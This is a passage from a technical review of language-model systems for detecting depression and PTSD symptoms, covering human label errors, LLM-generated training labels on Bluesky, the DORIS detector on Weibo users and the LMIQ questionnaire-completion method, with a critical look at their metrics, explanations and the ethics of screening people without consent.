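There is little evidence on individual symptoms, because only 104 of the test sentences showed any symptom. Bao and Otero also note that a 27-billion-parameter model wrote the guidelines, so part of the gain may come from its size. On the depression sentences in PsySym, which other annotators had labelled, the guidelines scored 0.598 and the bare definitions 0.594. The guidelines may therefore partly reflect BDI-Sen's own labelling conventions.

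Recognising that a symptom is absent remains harder than naming it. Li, Barata and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate Generation and Definition-Guided Verification for Sentence-Level Depression Symptom Recognition*, separated the two steps on ReDSM5, in which a psychologist had also marked sentences that contradict a symptom. A small fine-tuned encoder, which classifies text but doesn't generate it, named the right symptom for 93% of 324 test sentences, against 81% for a DeepSeek model given only a prompt. Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the DeepSeek model to decide whether a symptom was present or absent, and gave it the symptom's definition. It was 78% accurate, compared with 75.5% for a model that answered "present" almost every time.

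The question researchers ask a model can affect whether its ratings are too high or too low. *Structure vs. Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, 2026) used much newer models, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B, to rate the severity of depression in whole Reddit posts. When asked directly for a severity level, the models placed 47% to 77% of posts above the human label. When Chen instead had them mark which PHQ-9 symptoms each post showed, with a quotation for each, and converted the number of symptoms into a severity level, the ratings were too low. In one of the two collections, both Claude and DeepSeek found about one symptom in every two posts, and the counts put 49 of the 56 severe posts in a lower class, even with cut-offs fitted to labelled data. The quotations were almost all accurate, so invented evidence didn't explain the low ratings. People writing posts mention only a few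 of the symptoms an interviewer would ask about, so a short list of symptoms is a poor guide to severity.

### Faults in the human labels

All these scores are measured against the human labels, and there is good evidence that many of those labels are wrong. Rizwan and colleagues report that a researcher in the Twitter study settled 71 disagreements between their own labels and Claude Opus 5.5's. The final label matched the model's in 47 tweets, the researcher's original label in 17 and neither in 7. Either the first human labels were too generous or the model's answers swayed the researcher, and we can't know which from this study design.

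Milintsevich, Sirts and Dias (2024), in *Your Model Is Not Predicting Depression Well And That Is Why*, checked the labels for loss of interest or pleasure in PRIMATE, a set of 2,003 posts from a Reddit forum for help with depression. Five crowd workers had labelled the posts for the nine PHQ-9 symptoms. The reported agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.67 at first and 0.85 after some involvement from mental health professionals. Milintsevich and colleagues became suspicious because larger classifiers did worse than a small one on loss of interest or pleasure. Sirts, a practising clinical psychology intern, then relabelled 170 posts for that symptom. She used "mentioned" for posts that touch on it and "answerable" for posts with clear evidence of it, such as a writer who used to enjoy hours of YouTube and no longer does.

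Sirts judged that 27% of the posts PRIMATE marks as showing loss of interest or pleasure mentioned it, and 9% gave clear evidence of it. PRIMATE's original labels had a kappa of 0.09 with "mentioned" and 0.03 with "answerable", barely better than chance. In 18 of the 170 posts, the writer described someone else. Many of the wrongly marked posts were closer to inner tension, a separate item on the MADRS.

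Milintsevich and colleagues started with a random set of 200 posts and kept the 170 where a classifier had got at least one symptom wrong. The 170 posts aren't a random sample, but the selection removed only 30. A bigger reservation is that only one person re-annotated them, for a symptom that clinicians find hard to judge. Even so, the contrast with PRIMATE's original kappa of 0.85 is a warning that raters can agree closely on a standard that a clinician would reject.

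Human labels sometimes differ because the definitions do. The 392 ReDSM5 posts without any DSM-5 symptom had all come up as possible evidence in the earlier BDI-II labelling, and Bao and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the stricter DSM-5 definitions. Other labels look like errors. Chen found a text that appears twice in DepSeverity, one of the two collections in the severity test, labelled "minimum" once and "severe" once. In DepSign, the other collection, about 1,500 posts carry a tag showing that text had been removed or deleted. Their median length is 11 words, and 43% of them are still labelled as moderate or severe depression.

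### Llama's labels as training data on Bluesky

Labelling errors matter more when other models learn from the labels. For *Building Trustworthy Mental Health Benchmarks on Bluesky*, Chhetri, Dutta and Das (2026) used keyword searches to collect public posts from Bluesky, a social network with an open data stream. Llama-3-8B then answered a yes-or-no question about each post, without seeing the thread or the user's other posts. It judged whether the writer expressed suicidal thoughts of their own in 8,346 posts, and whether the writer disclosed any mental health distress of their own, such as depression, anxiety or panic, in another 9,988.

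Two annotators with a computing background and no clinical training checked a sample from each set. They labelled every post separately and settled their disagreements together.

| | Suicidal ideation | Mental health distress |
|---|---|---|
| Posts checked | 276 | 250 |
| Positive for Llama and people | 36 | 42 |
| Positive for Llama only | 2 | 110 |
| Positive for people only | 29 | 1 |
| Negative for both | 209 | 97 |
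| Llama's precision | 0.947 | 0.276 |
| Llama's recall | 0.554 | 0.977 |
| Kappa, Llama and people | 0.636 | 0.222 |
| Kappa between the two people | 0.762 | 0.595 |

When the same model labelled posts for suicidal ideation, nearly all the posts it flagged were positive, but it missed 29 of 65 positive posts, often short ones that expressed a wish to die indirectly. For mental health distress, it found 42 of 43 positive posts but wrongly flagged 110 others, including awareness campaigns, posts about public figures, messages of support and figurative uses of "depressing" or "panic". DepreSym's second condition was meant to exclude false alarms like these.

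Llama's recall on the full set of suicidal-ideation posts was probably higher than the 0.554 measured on the sample. Llama labelled 14% of the sample positive, but 26% of the full set. If the error rates in the sample hold for the rest, recall over the full set is about 0.73. Precision is unaffected.

The division of labour proposed for DepreSym would therefore suit only the distress task. If people read only the posts that Llama had flagged for distress, they would remove 110 false alarms and miss one true case. If they read only the posts it had flagged for suicidal ideation, they would remove two false alarms and miss 29 true cases.

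Chhetri and colleagues then trained smaller classifiers on Llama's labels. The best one for mental health distress had an F1 of 0.905 when tested against Llama's labels, and they describe this score as a measure of how well the classifier reproduces Llama's labelling. Llama's own F1 against the people's labels was 0.431. A classifier that copied Llama perfectly would score 1.0 against Llama's labels but 0.431 against the people's, because it would repeat Llama's mistakes, such as flagging awareness campaigns. Cross-validation, which trains on part of the data and tests on the rest in turn, can't reveal these mistakes because the labels on the held-out posts contain them too.

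Llama labelled 61% of the sample as showing distress, while people labelled 17%. The extra posts share features that any text classifier can learn, so a classifier trained on Llama's labels can easily reproduce its errors. For suicidal ideation, the best classifier had an F1 of 0.92 against Llama's labels in cross-validation, while Llama's labels scored 0.70 against people's. The same classifier reached only 0.77 on a single held-out part of the posts, and the slightly larger training sets in cross-validation can hardly explain that difference. Nguyen and colleagues trained their symptom classifiers on pattern-based labels but avoided this circularity by testing them on posts that people had labelled.

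*BanglishDepYT* (2026) describes a similar use of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, to label 101,000 comments on Bengali YouTube videos as depressive or not. In an initial check on 1,000 comments, the model agreed with people 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.611. The researchers then discarded 4,929 ambiguous cases and used the other 96,071 labels for training. At the error rate from the check, about 18,000 of those labels would be wrong, though discarding the ambiguous cases should lower the number. Neither the agreement nor the kappa shows whether the errors are mostly misses or mostly false alarms. Llama had a similar kappa, 0.636, for suicidal ideation on Bluesky, and nearly all of its errors were misses.

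## DORIS: labelled social media posts as input to a tree classifier

DORIS needs a language model for every new person, unlike the Bluesky classifiers, which learned from a language model's labels and could then run without it. GPT-3.5 marks symptoms in the person's posts, and a tree classifier takes the marks as part of its input. Lan, Cheng and colleagues (2024) built DORIS at Tsinghua University and describe it in the preprint *Depression Detection on Social Media with Large Language Models*. Lan, Han and colleagues (2025) presented a revised version under the same title in the industry track of EMNLP, a natural language processing conference. Its abstract describes the same design but omits the preprint's headline result, a gain of 0.036 in AUPRC over the best earlier system. The results below come from the preprint, except where other researchers ran DORIS themselves.

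### From posts to a prediction

Lan and colleagues wrote a template for each of the nine DSM-5 symptoms, a long first-person list of phrases. The one for fatigue includes "listless" and "feeling a heavy body". An embedding model called gte-small turns each post and each template into a list of several hundred numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. DORIS measures the cosine similarity between a post and each template, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. It then averages the nine similarities:

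risk of post p = (1/9) × [cos(p, A) + cos(p, B) + … + cos(p, I)]

Here A to I are the templates, from depressed mood (A) to thoughts of suicide (I). GPT-3.5 labels only the posts with the highest risk, for example the top 20%, and the rest get a zero for each of the nine templates.

The prompt tells GPT-3.5 to act as a psychiatrist and list the letters of the symptoms that the post's author shows, or to answer "None". The answer (G, I), for guilt and suicidal thoughts, becomes the vector (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1). DORIS then averages the vectors E over all N of the person's posts, including the ones that GPT-3.5 never read:

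symptom feature = (E₁ + E₂ + … + E_N) / N

Suppose someone has written 50 posts and 10 pass the filter. GPT-3.5 marks low mood in five of them, sleep trouble in three and guilt in one. The symptom feature is (0.10, 0, 0, 0.06, 0, 0, 0.02, 0, 0).

A second set of templates, for anger, disgust, anxiety, happiness and sadness, picks out emotional posts. GPT-3.5 receives the person's emotional posts with their dates and summarises how the person's mood developed, which Lan and colleagues call the mood course. DORIS averages the summary's embedding with those of the n emotional posts. It also averages the embeddings of all N posts, to keep information that the filters discard:

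mood feature = (sum of the n emotional posts' embeddings + the summary's embedding) / (n + 1)

history feature = (sum of all N posts' embeddings) / N

input to the trees = [mood feature + history feature, symptom feature]

Suppose for simplicity that an embedding has two numbers instead of several hundred. The person's nine emotional posts have an average embedding of (0.6, 0.1), and the summary's embedding is (0.8, 0.1). The mood feature is therefore ((9 × 0.6 + 0.8) / 10, (9 × 0.1 + 0.1) / 10) = (0.62, 0.10). The history feature is the average over all 50 posts, (0.2, 0.5), and adding it to the mood feature gives (0.82, 0.60). The trees receive 11 numbers, these two followed by the nine symptom shares.

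Gradient boosting builds small decision trees one after another and fits each new tree to the errors that the earlier ones left. After m trees, the running score is

G_m(x) = G_{m−1}(x) + ν × h_m(x)

where h_m is the newest tree and ν, the learning rate, shrinks its contribution. DORIS predicts depression if the final score is above zero. For the person above, the score might start at −2.9, which corresponds to a 5% chance of depression. One tree might add 1.9 because the low-mood share is over 0.05, and another 1.3 because the first embedding number is over 0.7. The score is then 0.3, so DORIS predicts depression. A real model adds up many smaller steps.

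### Results on 20,000 Weibo users

Lan and colleagues tested DORIS on SWDD, a collection of posts from the Chinese microblogging site Sina Weibo. They kept 1,000 depressed users and 19,000 controls to match the roughly 5% of the population who are depressed, whereas most earlier collections had one depressed user for every one to four controls. They kept only posts from the six months before each user's last post, which left about 69 per user in both groups. A fifth of the users, 200 depressed and 3,800 controls, formed the test set.

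| System | Precision | Recall | AUC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies and boosted trees | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| gte-small | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| BERT | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Mood2Content | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| ChatGPT, asked directly | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| MentalLLaMA, asked directly | 0.09 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| DORIS | 0.76 or 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.81 |

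Mood2Content comes from the researchers who made SWDD, and MentalLLaMA is an open language model that its developers adapted to mental health text.

DORIS has two precision figures in the table because the preprint's numbers conflict. It reports 0.7596 for both precision and F1, but that precision and the reported recall of 0.79 give an F1 of 0.7745. At that recall, DORIS found 158 of the 200 depressed users. If the precision is right, DORIS flagged 208 people, 50 of them wrongly. If the F1 is right, it flagged 216, 58 of them wrongly, and its precision was 0.73. Mood2Content found 140 with 54 false alarms, so DORIS does better in either case. The gte-small figures are consistent only if the preprint has them in the wrong columns, so the table above lists them in the order that fits.

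The symptom labels account for DORIS's lead over Mood2Content. Without them, AUPRC falls from 0.813 to 0.774, just below Mood2Content's 0.777. It falls to 0.793 without the mood feature and to 0.782 without the history feature. Lan and colleagues report one figure for each variant, without a margin of error. With 200 depressed users, an AUPRC near 0.8 has a standard error of roughly 0.03. Comparing variants on the same users removes some of this noise, but a difference of 0.04 on a single test set is still modest evidence that the labels help.

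The preprint doesn't compare GPT-3.5's symptom labels with human ones. ChatGPT flagged far too many sentences in DepreSym, though the tree classifier can correct for over-labelling if it is constant.

### Filtering posts before labelling

The 20,000 users wrote about 1.38 million posts, so labelling the top 20% takes about 277,000 requests to GPT-3.5 instead of one for every post. When Lan and colleagues raised the labelled share from 0 to 100%, AUPRC rose throughout, but it was already close to its final level at 20%. This doesn't show that the filter catches nearly all symptoms, because the history feature includes every post and the trees may use it to recover some of what the filter drops.

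Letting a symptom-free post through the filter costs money but does little harm, because GPT-3.5 can still answer "None". The filter mattered more in *Population-Level Profiling of DSM-5 Depressive Symptom Language Among Twitter Users*, where the classifier found a symptom in most of the posts that passed. Missed posts are a bigger problem for DORIS, because it treats them as symptom-free.

Averaging a post's similarity over nine symptom templates is likely to miss some posts that describe only one symptom. As a made-up example, a post about four sleepless nights might have a similarity of 0.9 to the sleep template and 0.2 to each of the others, for an average of 0.28. It would rank below a vaguely gloomy post with a similarity of 0.4 to all nine. The psychomotor template also covers only agitation, with words like "restless" and "fidgety", and leaves out slowness, the other half of that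 symptom.

Later systems choose posts differently. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *WPG-MoE*, score each post by its closest symptoms instead of the average over all nine. *End-to-End Learnable Psychiatric Scale Guided Risky Post Screening* (2025) trains the filter together with the detector. When Li and colleagues ran this end-to-end system and DORIS on the same data, the end-to-end system did better on a Twitter collection (AUPRC 0.82 against 0.78) and much worse on SWDD (0.47 against 0.70). The two systems use different detectors, so the filter may not explain either gap.

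### 1,480 false alarms from asking ChatGPT directly

The simplest alternative to DORIS is to give ChatGPT a user's posts and ask whether the user is depressed. On the test set, this method had a recall of 0.71, so it identified 142 of the 200 depressed users. Its precision was 0.0875, so it flagged about 1,622 people in total.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed | 142 | 58 | 200 |
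| Control | 1,480 | 2,320 | 3,800 |

ChatGPT flagged 39% of the controls, who outnumber the depressed users 19 to one. If the two groups were the same size, the same error rates would give a precision of 0.65. Lan and colleagues point out that people without depression also sometimes post something gloomy. DORIS calculates the share of each person's posts that are gloomy, and the trees learn from the training users how large a share is unusual.

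The comparison between DORIS (AUPRC 0.81) and ChatGPT (0.08) is not entirely fair. ChatGPT's reported AUC of 0.66 is the average of its recall (0.71) and specificity (0.61), as it would be if ChatGPT had answered only yes or no. AUC and AUPRC measure ranking, and yes-or-no answers only split the 4,000 people into two groups. DORIS also learned from 14,000 labelled users, while ChatGPT was given no labelled examples. A fairer test would have ChatGPT score each user and use the training users to choose the cut-off. When a user's history was too long, ChatGPT was also given only the most recent posts. Lan and colleagues argue that this didn't cause the false alarms, but they report no test of it.

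### How the users got their labels

SWDD has two kinds of depressed users. Some had disclosed a diagnosis in their posts. Experts judged the others very likely depressed after reading their posts and applying medical criteria. Lan and colleagues kept only the second kind, reasoning that users who disclose a diagnosis are easy to spot and that a detector is most useful for people without one.

*CNSocialDepress* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) supports the first reason. Four researchers with expertise in psychology annotated posts by 116 SWDD users who had disclosed a diagnosis and 117 controls. They marked 555 mentions of medication, diagnoses or doctors among the disclosers and two among the controls. Physical symptoms such as insomnia separated the groups much less sharply, with 768 mentions against 126.

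Lan and colleagues therefore removed the disclosing users and did not need to delete individual disclosure posts. This works only if SWDD correctly records who disclosed. Li and colleagues checked the 2,277 depressed users whom SWDD lists as non-disclosing and found that 399 of them (17.5%) had disclosed. One had written about a recent diagnosis and treatment. If Lan and colleagues' 1,000 users were a random draw from that group, about 175 would have disclosed, including about 35 in the test set. Lan and colleagues' expert screening may have removed some of these users, and limiting the posts to six months may have excluded others' disclosures, but the preprint does not report how many.

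The screening may also have made the test easier. It kept fewer than half of the non-disclosing depressed users, and if the experts dropped the doubtful ones, the clearest cases remain.

A more basic problem is that the labels and the predictions come from the same text. Experts assigned the labels by reading the posts for signs of depression under medical criteria, and GPT-3.5 then marks DSM-5 symptoms in the same posts. Psychologists call this criterion contamination, and it inflates accuracy. The gain from 0.774 to 0.813 may show that GPT-3.5 notices what the annotators noticed, which is a weaker finding than agreement with a clinical interview or even a questionnaire. Annotators' judgments also vary. Xu and colleagues' annotators, who used a different scheme and did not see the SWDD labels, labelled some users differently.

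### What averaging removes

Suppose two people have 50 posts each. One writes five posts within two weeks, each showing a different symptom, and the other writes the same five posts over six months. Both have a symptom feature with five entries of 0.02 (one post in 50), although only the first could meet the DSM-5 rule of five symptoms within two weeks. If the first person had written the same five posts among 500, each entry would be 0.002.

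DORIS uses dates only in the mood summary, which is one of n + 1 items in the mood feature. For the invented person with nine emotional posts, the summary has a weight of one-tenth. The drop in AUPRC without the mood feature doesn't show whether the summary helps, because Lan and colleagues removed the emotional posts' embeddings along with it.

Applying the two-week rule to posts would be difficult in any case. A user with 69 posts over six months writes about five per fortnight, and GPT-3.5 reads about one of them. Nguyen and colleagues, and later Li and colleagues, consider posting histories too sparse for strict two-week rules. As a compromise, Li and colleagues merge neighbouring symptom posts into blocks and score each block by its length, range of symptoms and signs of impairment.

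The DORIS paper also tested which depressed users are hard to detect. Annotators sorted 360 of them, from SWDD, Twitter and eRisk, by the kind of evidence in their posts. Of these, 170 had disclosed a diagnosis or treatment, 96 mentioned symptoms repeatedly over time, and 23 had a few intense posts, for instance about self-harm, among otherwise ordinary ones. Six existing detectors did worst on those 23. The group is small, but averaging over posts should hurt its detection most, because three posts about suicide among 300 give a share of only 0.01.

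### DORIS on other collections

Lan and colleagues list their use of a single dataset as a limitation. Li and colleagues have since run both DORIS and the nine-score model from Nguyen and colleagues (2022) on three datasets. The table gives the AUPRC results and the AUPRC expected by chance.

| Trained on | Tested on | Chance level | Nine scores (2022) | DORIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWDD | SWDD | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
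| SWDD | Twitter | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| SWDD | eRisk | 0.11 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Twitter | SWDD | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Twitter | Twitter | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Twitter | eRisk | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| eRisk | SWDD | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| eRisk | Twitter | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| eRisk | eRisk | 0.11 | 0.68 | 0.48 |

The older model is ahead by about 0.1 or more in five of the nine rows, and the other four are close. On SWDD, DORIS reaches an AUPRC of 0.70, against 0.81 in the preprint, although a higher share of depressed users should make a high score easier to reach. The two SWDD tests used different users because Li and colleagues kept the disclosers.

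These runs come from the developers of a competing system, who may not have tuned DORIS as carefully as its own developers would. The eRisk test set also has only about ten depressed users, so the eRisk rows are unreliable. Still, the pattern fits Nguyen and colleagues' transfer results. DORIS gives the trees nine symptom shares and several hundred embedding numbers, and the embeddings add information about topic and style that symptom scores leave out.

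### Explanations written after the verdict

DORIS also produces a written explanation for each prediction. After the trees make a prediction, GPT-3.5 receives it along with the mood summary, the posts with symptom labels and an instruction to explain the prediction. It doesn't receive the trees or the embedding numbers that make up most of their input, so its explanation can't show why the trees made that prediction. It uses the posts to justify the prediction, and would do the same for the 50 or 58 controls whom DORIS wrongly flagged.

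The preprint's example is a user who posted from April to July 2015. The displayed posts are labelled with agitation on 30 April, low mood on 8 May and 22 July, and weight loss on 10 July. Among these posts, no two-week period contains more than two symptoms. The explanation nevertheless describes the pattern as "warranting a diagnosis of depression", and one of the signs it cites, a desire for isolation, is not a DSM-5 symptom. The example omits some of the user's posts, which might add symptoms, but the two-week rule doesn't appear in the explanation.

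Researchers could easily test such explanations by giving GPT-3.5 the opposite verdict for the same user and seeing whether it argues for that just as fluently, or by deleting the posts that an explanation cites and running the trees again. Lan and colleagues report neither test. The labelled posts are more useful to a clinician than the explanation, because the labels are part of the trees' input and the clinician can check them against the text.

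### Screening people who did not consent

Lan and colleagues think depression detection is most valuable for helping experts find undiagnosed people online and intervene where appropriate. They consider it an advantage that people can conceal less in their posts than in a hospital assessment. But users didn't agree to a health assessment by posting on Weibo. Some who haven't mentioned depression may not know they have it, but others may have decided to keep it private, and DORIS would flag both.

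In the preprint's ethics statement, Lan and colleagues say that the dataset is public, that they followed its providers' rules and OpenAI's terms, and that they disguised the example posts. This is a reasonable defence of research on an existing dataset, but it doesn't address their intended use, in which the system would send new people's posts to a commercial provider and infer a medical condition from them. Li and colleagues' system avoids part of this problem because it needs a large outside model only during training, and then handles new users with a small model that can run locally.

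Lan and colleagues argue for screening because stigma and lack of awareness keep many people from seeking help, and because over 75% of people with depression in low- and middle-income countries get no treatment. Whether screening would help these people depends on what happens after a user is flagged, which Lan and colleagues have not yet studied. On the more favourable reading of the error rates in their test, screening a million users would flag about 52,000 people, 12,500 of them wrongly, and miss 10,500 who are depressed.

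Other researchers are more cautious about intervention. *From Relevant Posts to Attributable Spans* (2026) describes a system for filling in the BDI-II from Reddit posts. Its ethics section advises against using the system's predictions for high-stakes decisions such as suicide-risk intervention. The section calls for privacy safeguards, clinical validation and human oversight before any deployment, but does not mention users' consent. A service that people sign up for would meet the objection about consent, and clinics could offer one to patients waiting for an assessment. But it would miss most of the people Lan and colleagues want to reach, because they haven't sought help.

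## LMIQ: a language model fills in questionnaires as the interviewee

DORIS needs filters to find a few relevant posts among hundreds. A language model reading an interview transcript can skip that search, but interviewees answer in their own words, while a questionnaire needs a number for every item. In *LLM Questionnaire Completion for Automatic Psychiatric Assessment*, Rosenman, Wolf and Hendler (2024) had a language model supply the numbers by answering as if it were the interviewee. They called the method LMIQ (Language Model for Impersonation-based Questionnaire Completion). It is an early two-stage method for interviews, and its main version used GPT-3.5.

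### From transcript to predicted score

Rosenman and colleagues used the 275 E-DAIC interviews, split into the official training, development and test sets. They predicted each participant's total scores on the PHQ-8 and the PCL-C, a checklist on which people rate 17 symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) from 1 to 5.

GPT-3.5 received a transcript, a question and an instruction to answer as the interviewee on a scale from 1 ("don't agree at all") to 5 ("very much agree"). The prompt included instructions to consider explicit and implicit cues, including the absence of symptoms, and to make "informed deductions" about matters such as stress and social life. Each question went to the model in a separate session so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones. With 135 questions and 275 people, that makes 37,125 requests.

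| Group | Questions | Source | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 70 | GPT-4, guided by the DSM-5 | "Do you avoid public transportation or being in crowds?" |
| Personality | 25 | GPT-4, from the five-factor model of personality | "Do you enjoy being the center of attention in social gatherings?" |
| Therapeutic | 15 | GPT-4, on family, trauma and resilience | "How quickly do you recover from setbacks or disappointments?" |
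| Direct | 25 | the 8 PHQ-8 and 17 PCL-C items | "How much are you feeling tired or having little energy?" |

The researchers edited GPT-4's questions by hand. They wanted a wide range of questions because psychiatric conditions often occur together and share symptoms. Some of the questions don't fit the scale. For example, the model had to return a number for "How do you react to stressful situations?", which can't be answered by agreeing or disagreeing.

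A random forest then predicts the two scores from the 135 numbers. It averages the predictions of a few hundred decision trees, each grown on a different random sample of the training participants, whereas DORIS's boosted trees correct one another in sequence. Suppose GPT-3.5 gives someone a 4 for sleep trouble and a 3 for hopelessness. One tree might place this person in a group of seven training participants with similar answers, whose PHQ-8 totals average 12, and so predict 12. Another might use different questions and predict 8. The forest's prediction is the average over all the trees, say 9.7. Rosenman and colleagues chose the number and depth of the trees by their results on the development part.

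### Errors on 56 people

The results are mean squared errors (MSE), the average squared difference between predicted and actual scores. Squaring gives large errors extra weight, so one error of 8 points counts as much as sixteen errors of 2 points. Taking the square root (RMSE) converts the figure back to questionnaire points.

| Method | Depression, development (MSE) | Depression, test (MSE) | Depression, test (RMSE) | PTSD, test (MSE) |
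|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMIQ with Mixtral | 18.5 | 18.1 | 4.2 | 163.8 |
| LMIQ with GPT-3.5 | 23.9 | 20.4 | 4.5 | 192.9 |
| GPT-3.5's answers to the questionnaire, summed | 27.6 | 24.2 | 4.9 | 195.6 |
| GPT-3.5 asked for the score | 35.6 | 33.4 | 5.8 | 336.5 |
| Guessing the mean | 32.1 | 42.8 | 6.5 | 407.2 |

Mixtral is an open model from the French company Mistral AI. The "asked for the score" row follows *The Capability of Large Language Models to Measure Psychiatric Functioning* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2023), in which Med-PaLM 2, a medical model from Google, estimated PHQ-8 and PCL-C scores directly from interviews.

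With only 56 test participants, these figures are imprecise. If prediction errors are roughly normal, the standard error of an MSE is about 19% of its value (√(2/56)), or 3.9 for LMIQ's MSE of 20.4. Comparisons between methods are somewhat more precise, because all the methods are tested on the same 56 people. But even if the squared errors of two methods had a correlation of 0.9, the difference between an MSE of 20.4 and one of 22.7 would have a standard error of nearly 2. Differences of two or three points on the test set are therefore weak evidence on their own that one method is better than another.

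LMIQ's advantage over guessing the mean is far larger than that. So is the drop in error from asking the model for a total (33.4) to asking for item scores and adding them up (24.2), and the development part shows a similar gap. Adding the forest and the 110 extra questions lowered the error further, to 20.4, but this gain is less certain. For PTSD, they barely improved on the plain sum.

Mixtral's 2.4-point lead over GPT-3.5 would also be weak evidence on its own, but Mixtral did better for both conditions and on both parts of the data, so the lead is probably not due to chance. Mixtral can run locally, which suits the interviews' licences.

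*Are LLMs effective psychological assessors?* (2025) also supports asking item by item. It compared several questionnaires with a plain request to judge whether a Reddit user was depressed, and found that the questionnaires can improve screening.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of role-play. The version that asks for a total drops both the separate items and the role-play. A fair test would give GPT-3.5 the same items but instruct it to rate the interviewee as an outside observer. Lin, working with other models, later found that a role-play instruction changed a median of only 8% of screening decisions compared with the questionnaire's own wording.

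Rosenman and colleagues also ran LMIQ on DAIC-WOZ, where its test RMSE of 4.30 and MAE of 3.46 were better than those of the published systems they list. All 189 DAIC-WOZ interviews are also in E-DAIC, so this result doesn't test LMIQ on a new population. Tang and colleagues have since reached an RMSE of 4.13 on the E-DAIC test set. They give 4.47 as the best earlier result, but they omit LMIQ, whose Mixtral version had an RMSE of 4.25.

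### Which questions the forest needs

To see what each group of questions contributed, the researchers refitted the forest with some groups left out. These are the depression results for GPT-3.5's answers:

| Questions used | Number | Development MSE | Test MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four groups | 135 | 23.9 | 20.4 |
| Direct and personality | 50 | 26.1 | 20.3 |
| Direct and therapeutic | 40 | 24.6 | 21.0 |
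| Direct and mental health | 95 | 22.6 | 22.1 |
| Direct only | 25 | 26.3 | 22.7 |
| All except direct | 110 | 25.9 | 23.8 |
| Mental health only | 70 | 24.9 | 25.4 |
| Therapeutic only | 15 | 32.7 | 26.9 |
| Personality only | 25 | 32.1 | 29.5 |

The top five rows all include the direct items and are within 2.5 points of each other on the test part. Their order also depends on which 56 people the forest is tested on. Adding the mental health questions to the direct items gives the best of these five results on the development part and the fourth-best on the test part, and adding the personality questions does the reverse. The direct items alone come last on both parts, though by less than a point, so the other questions may help a little, but these figures don't show which ones.

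The personality questions alone illustrate the noise. They did no better than guessing the mean on the development set (32.1 for both), but beat it by 13 points on the test set.

Rosenman and colleagues conclude that the other three groups of questions can give reasonable depression predictions without the direct items. The 23.8 result supports this, but those groups still include questions about depression. The mental health group has five on major depression and five on persistent depression, which ask about hopelessness, appetite, concentration, guilt and sleep.

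For PTSD, the full set of questions had the highest test error of the five versions with direct items, at 192.9, compared with 188.3 for the direct items alone and 166.6 for the direct and personality questions together. It also had the highest error of the five on the development part, but only narrowly (144.2 against 143.9). Using the full set therefore didn't help with PTSD, but 56 people in each part are too few to show that it did harm.

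The researchers also measured how much each question contributed to the forest's predictions. Two questions about sleep, one on trouble sleeping because of worry and one on changed sleep patterns, accounted for 0.34 of the total importance for depression. No other question had more than 0.03. Neither comes from the PHQ-8, which has its own sleep item. At least six of the 135 questions mention sleep, and a forest splits importance among near-duplicates more or less arbitrarily, so the ranking shows that sleep matters but not which wording works best. Ellie, the virtual interviewer, also asks about sleep, so GPT-3.5's answers to these questions were more likely to rest on something the participant had said than its answers about, say, agoraphobia.

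### A model tuned on Reddit posts

One baseline, MentaLLaMA, tests whether a model that learned from social media is useful for interviews. It was also a baseline for DORIS. Yang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *MentaLLaMA*, made it by training Meta's Llama 2 further on about 72,000 examples from ten collections, eight from Reddit, one from Twitter and one from text messages. Rosenman and colleagues describe it as a model tuned to detect depression, but only about 2% of the training examples come from the two collections labelled only for whether the writer is depressed. The rest cover tasks such as detecting stress or loneliness and sorting posts by disorder.

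In this comparison, MentaLLaMA wrote a short summary of each interviewee's mental state instead of filling in questionnaires. An OpenAI embedding model converted the summary into a list of numbers, and a random forest predicted the scores from them. GPT-3.5 went through the same procedure, and another baseline embedded the transcript instead of a summary.

| Input to the forest | Development MSE | Test MSE |
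|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5's summary | 29.8 | 35.8 |
| The transcript itself | 31.8 | 38.2 |
| MentaLLaMA's summary | 29.6 | 39.4 |
| Guessing the mean | 32.1 | 42.8 |

MentaLLaMA's summaries gave an error of 39.4, close to that of guessing the mean. This seems to be mostly because it wrote summaries, rather than because what a model learns from posts doesn't carry over to interviews. GPT-3.5 had an error of 20.4 when it answered questions and 35.8 when it wrote summaries, a far bigger difference than the 3.6 points between its summaries and MentaLLaMA's. On the development part, the two models' summaries did equally well. Rosenman and colleagues write that both kinds of summary consistently beat embedding the transcript, but MentaLLaMA's did slightly worse than that for depression on the test part.

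The two published sample summaries, apparently of the same person, suggest how information gets lost. GPT-3.5's summary includes irritability, a friendship the person had cut off and a loss of interest in activities. MentaLLaMA's summary omits all three, includes congestion and a break in education, and describes positive and negative experiences as balanced. This is only one example, but missing the loss of interest would be a serious error in a depression assessment.

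MentaLLaMA differs from GPT-3.5 in more than its training on posts. The version used here has 7 billion parameters and learned to label short texts and explain the labels, whereas interviews are long and contain much that is unrelated to health. To test transfer, researchers would need to run the original Llama 2 through the same procedure, to see whether training on posts helped or hurt, and have MentaLLaMA answer the 135 questions. Rosenman and colleagues did neither, and say that lack of time limited their experiments with MentaLLaMA.

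*Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026) reports that the effects of simple features, such as sentiment and references to oneself, agree between Reddit posts and DAIC-WOZ interviews. Even if the effects have the same direction in both settings, a classifier trained on posts can still do badly on interviews, for example because its cut-off is wrong for them.

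### Answers that nobody checked

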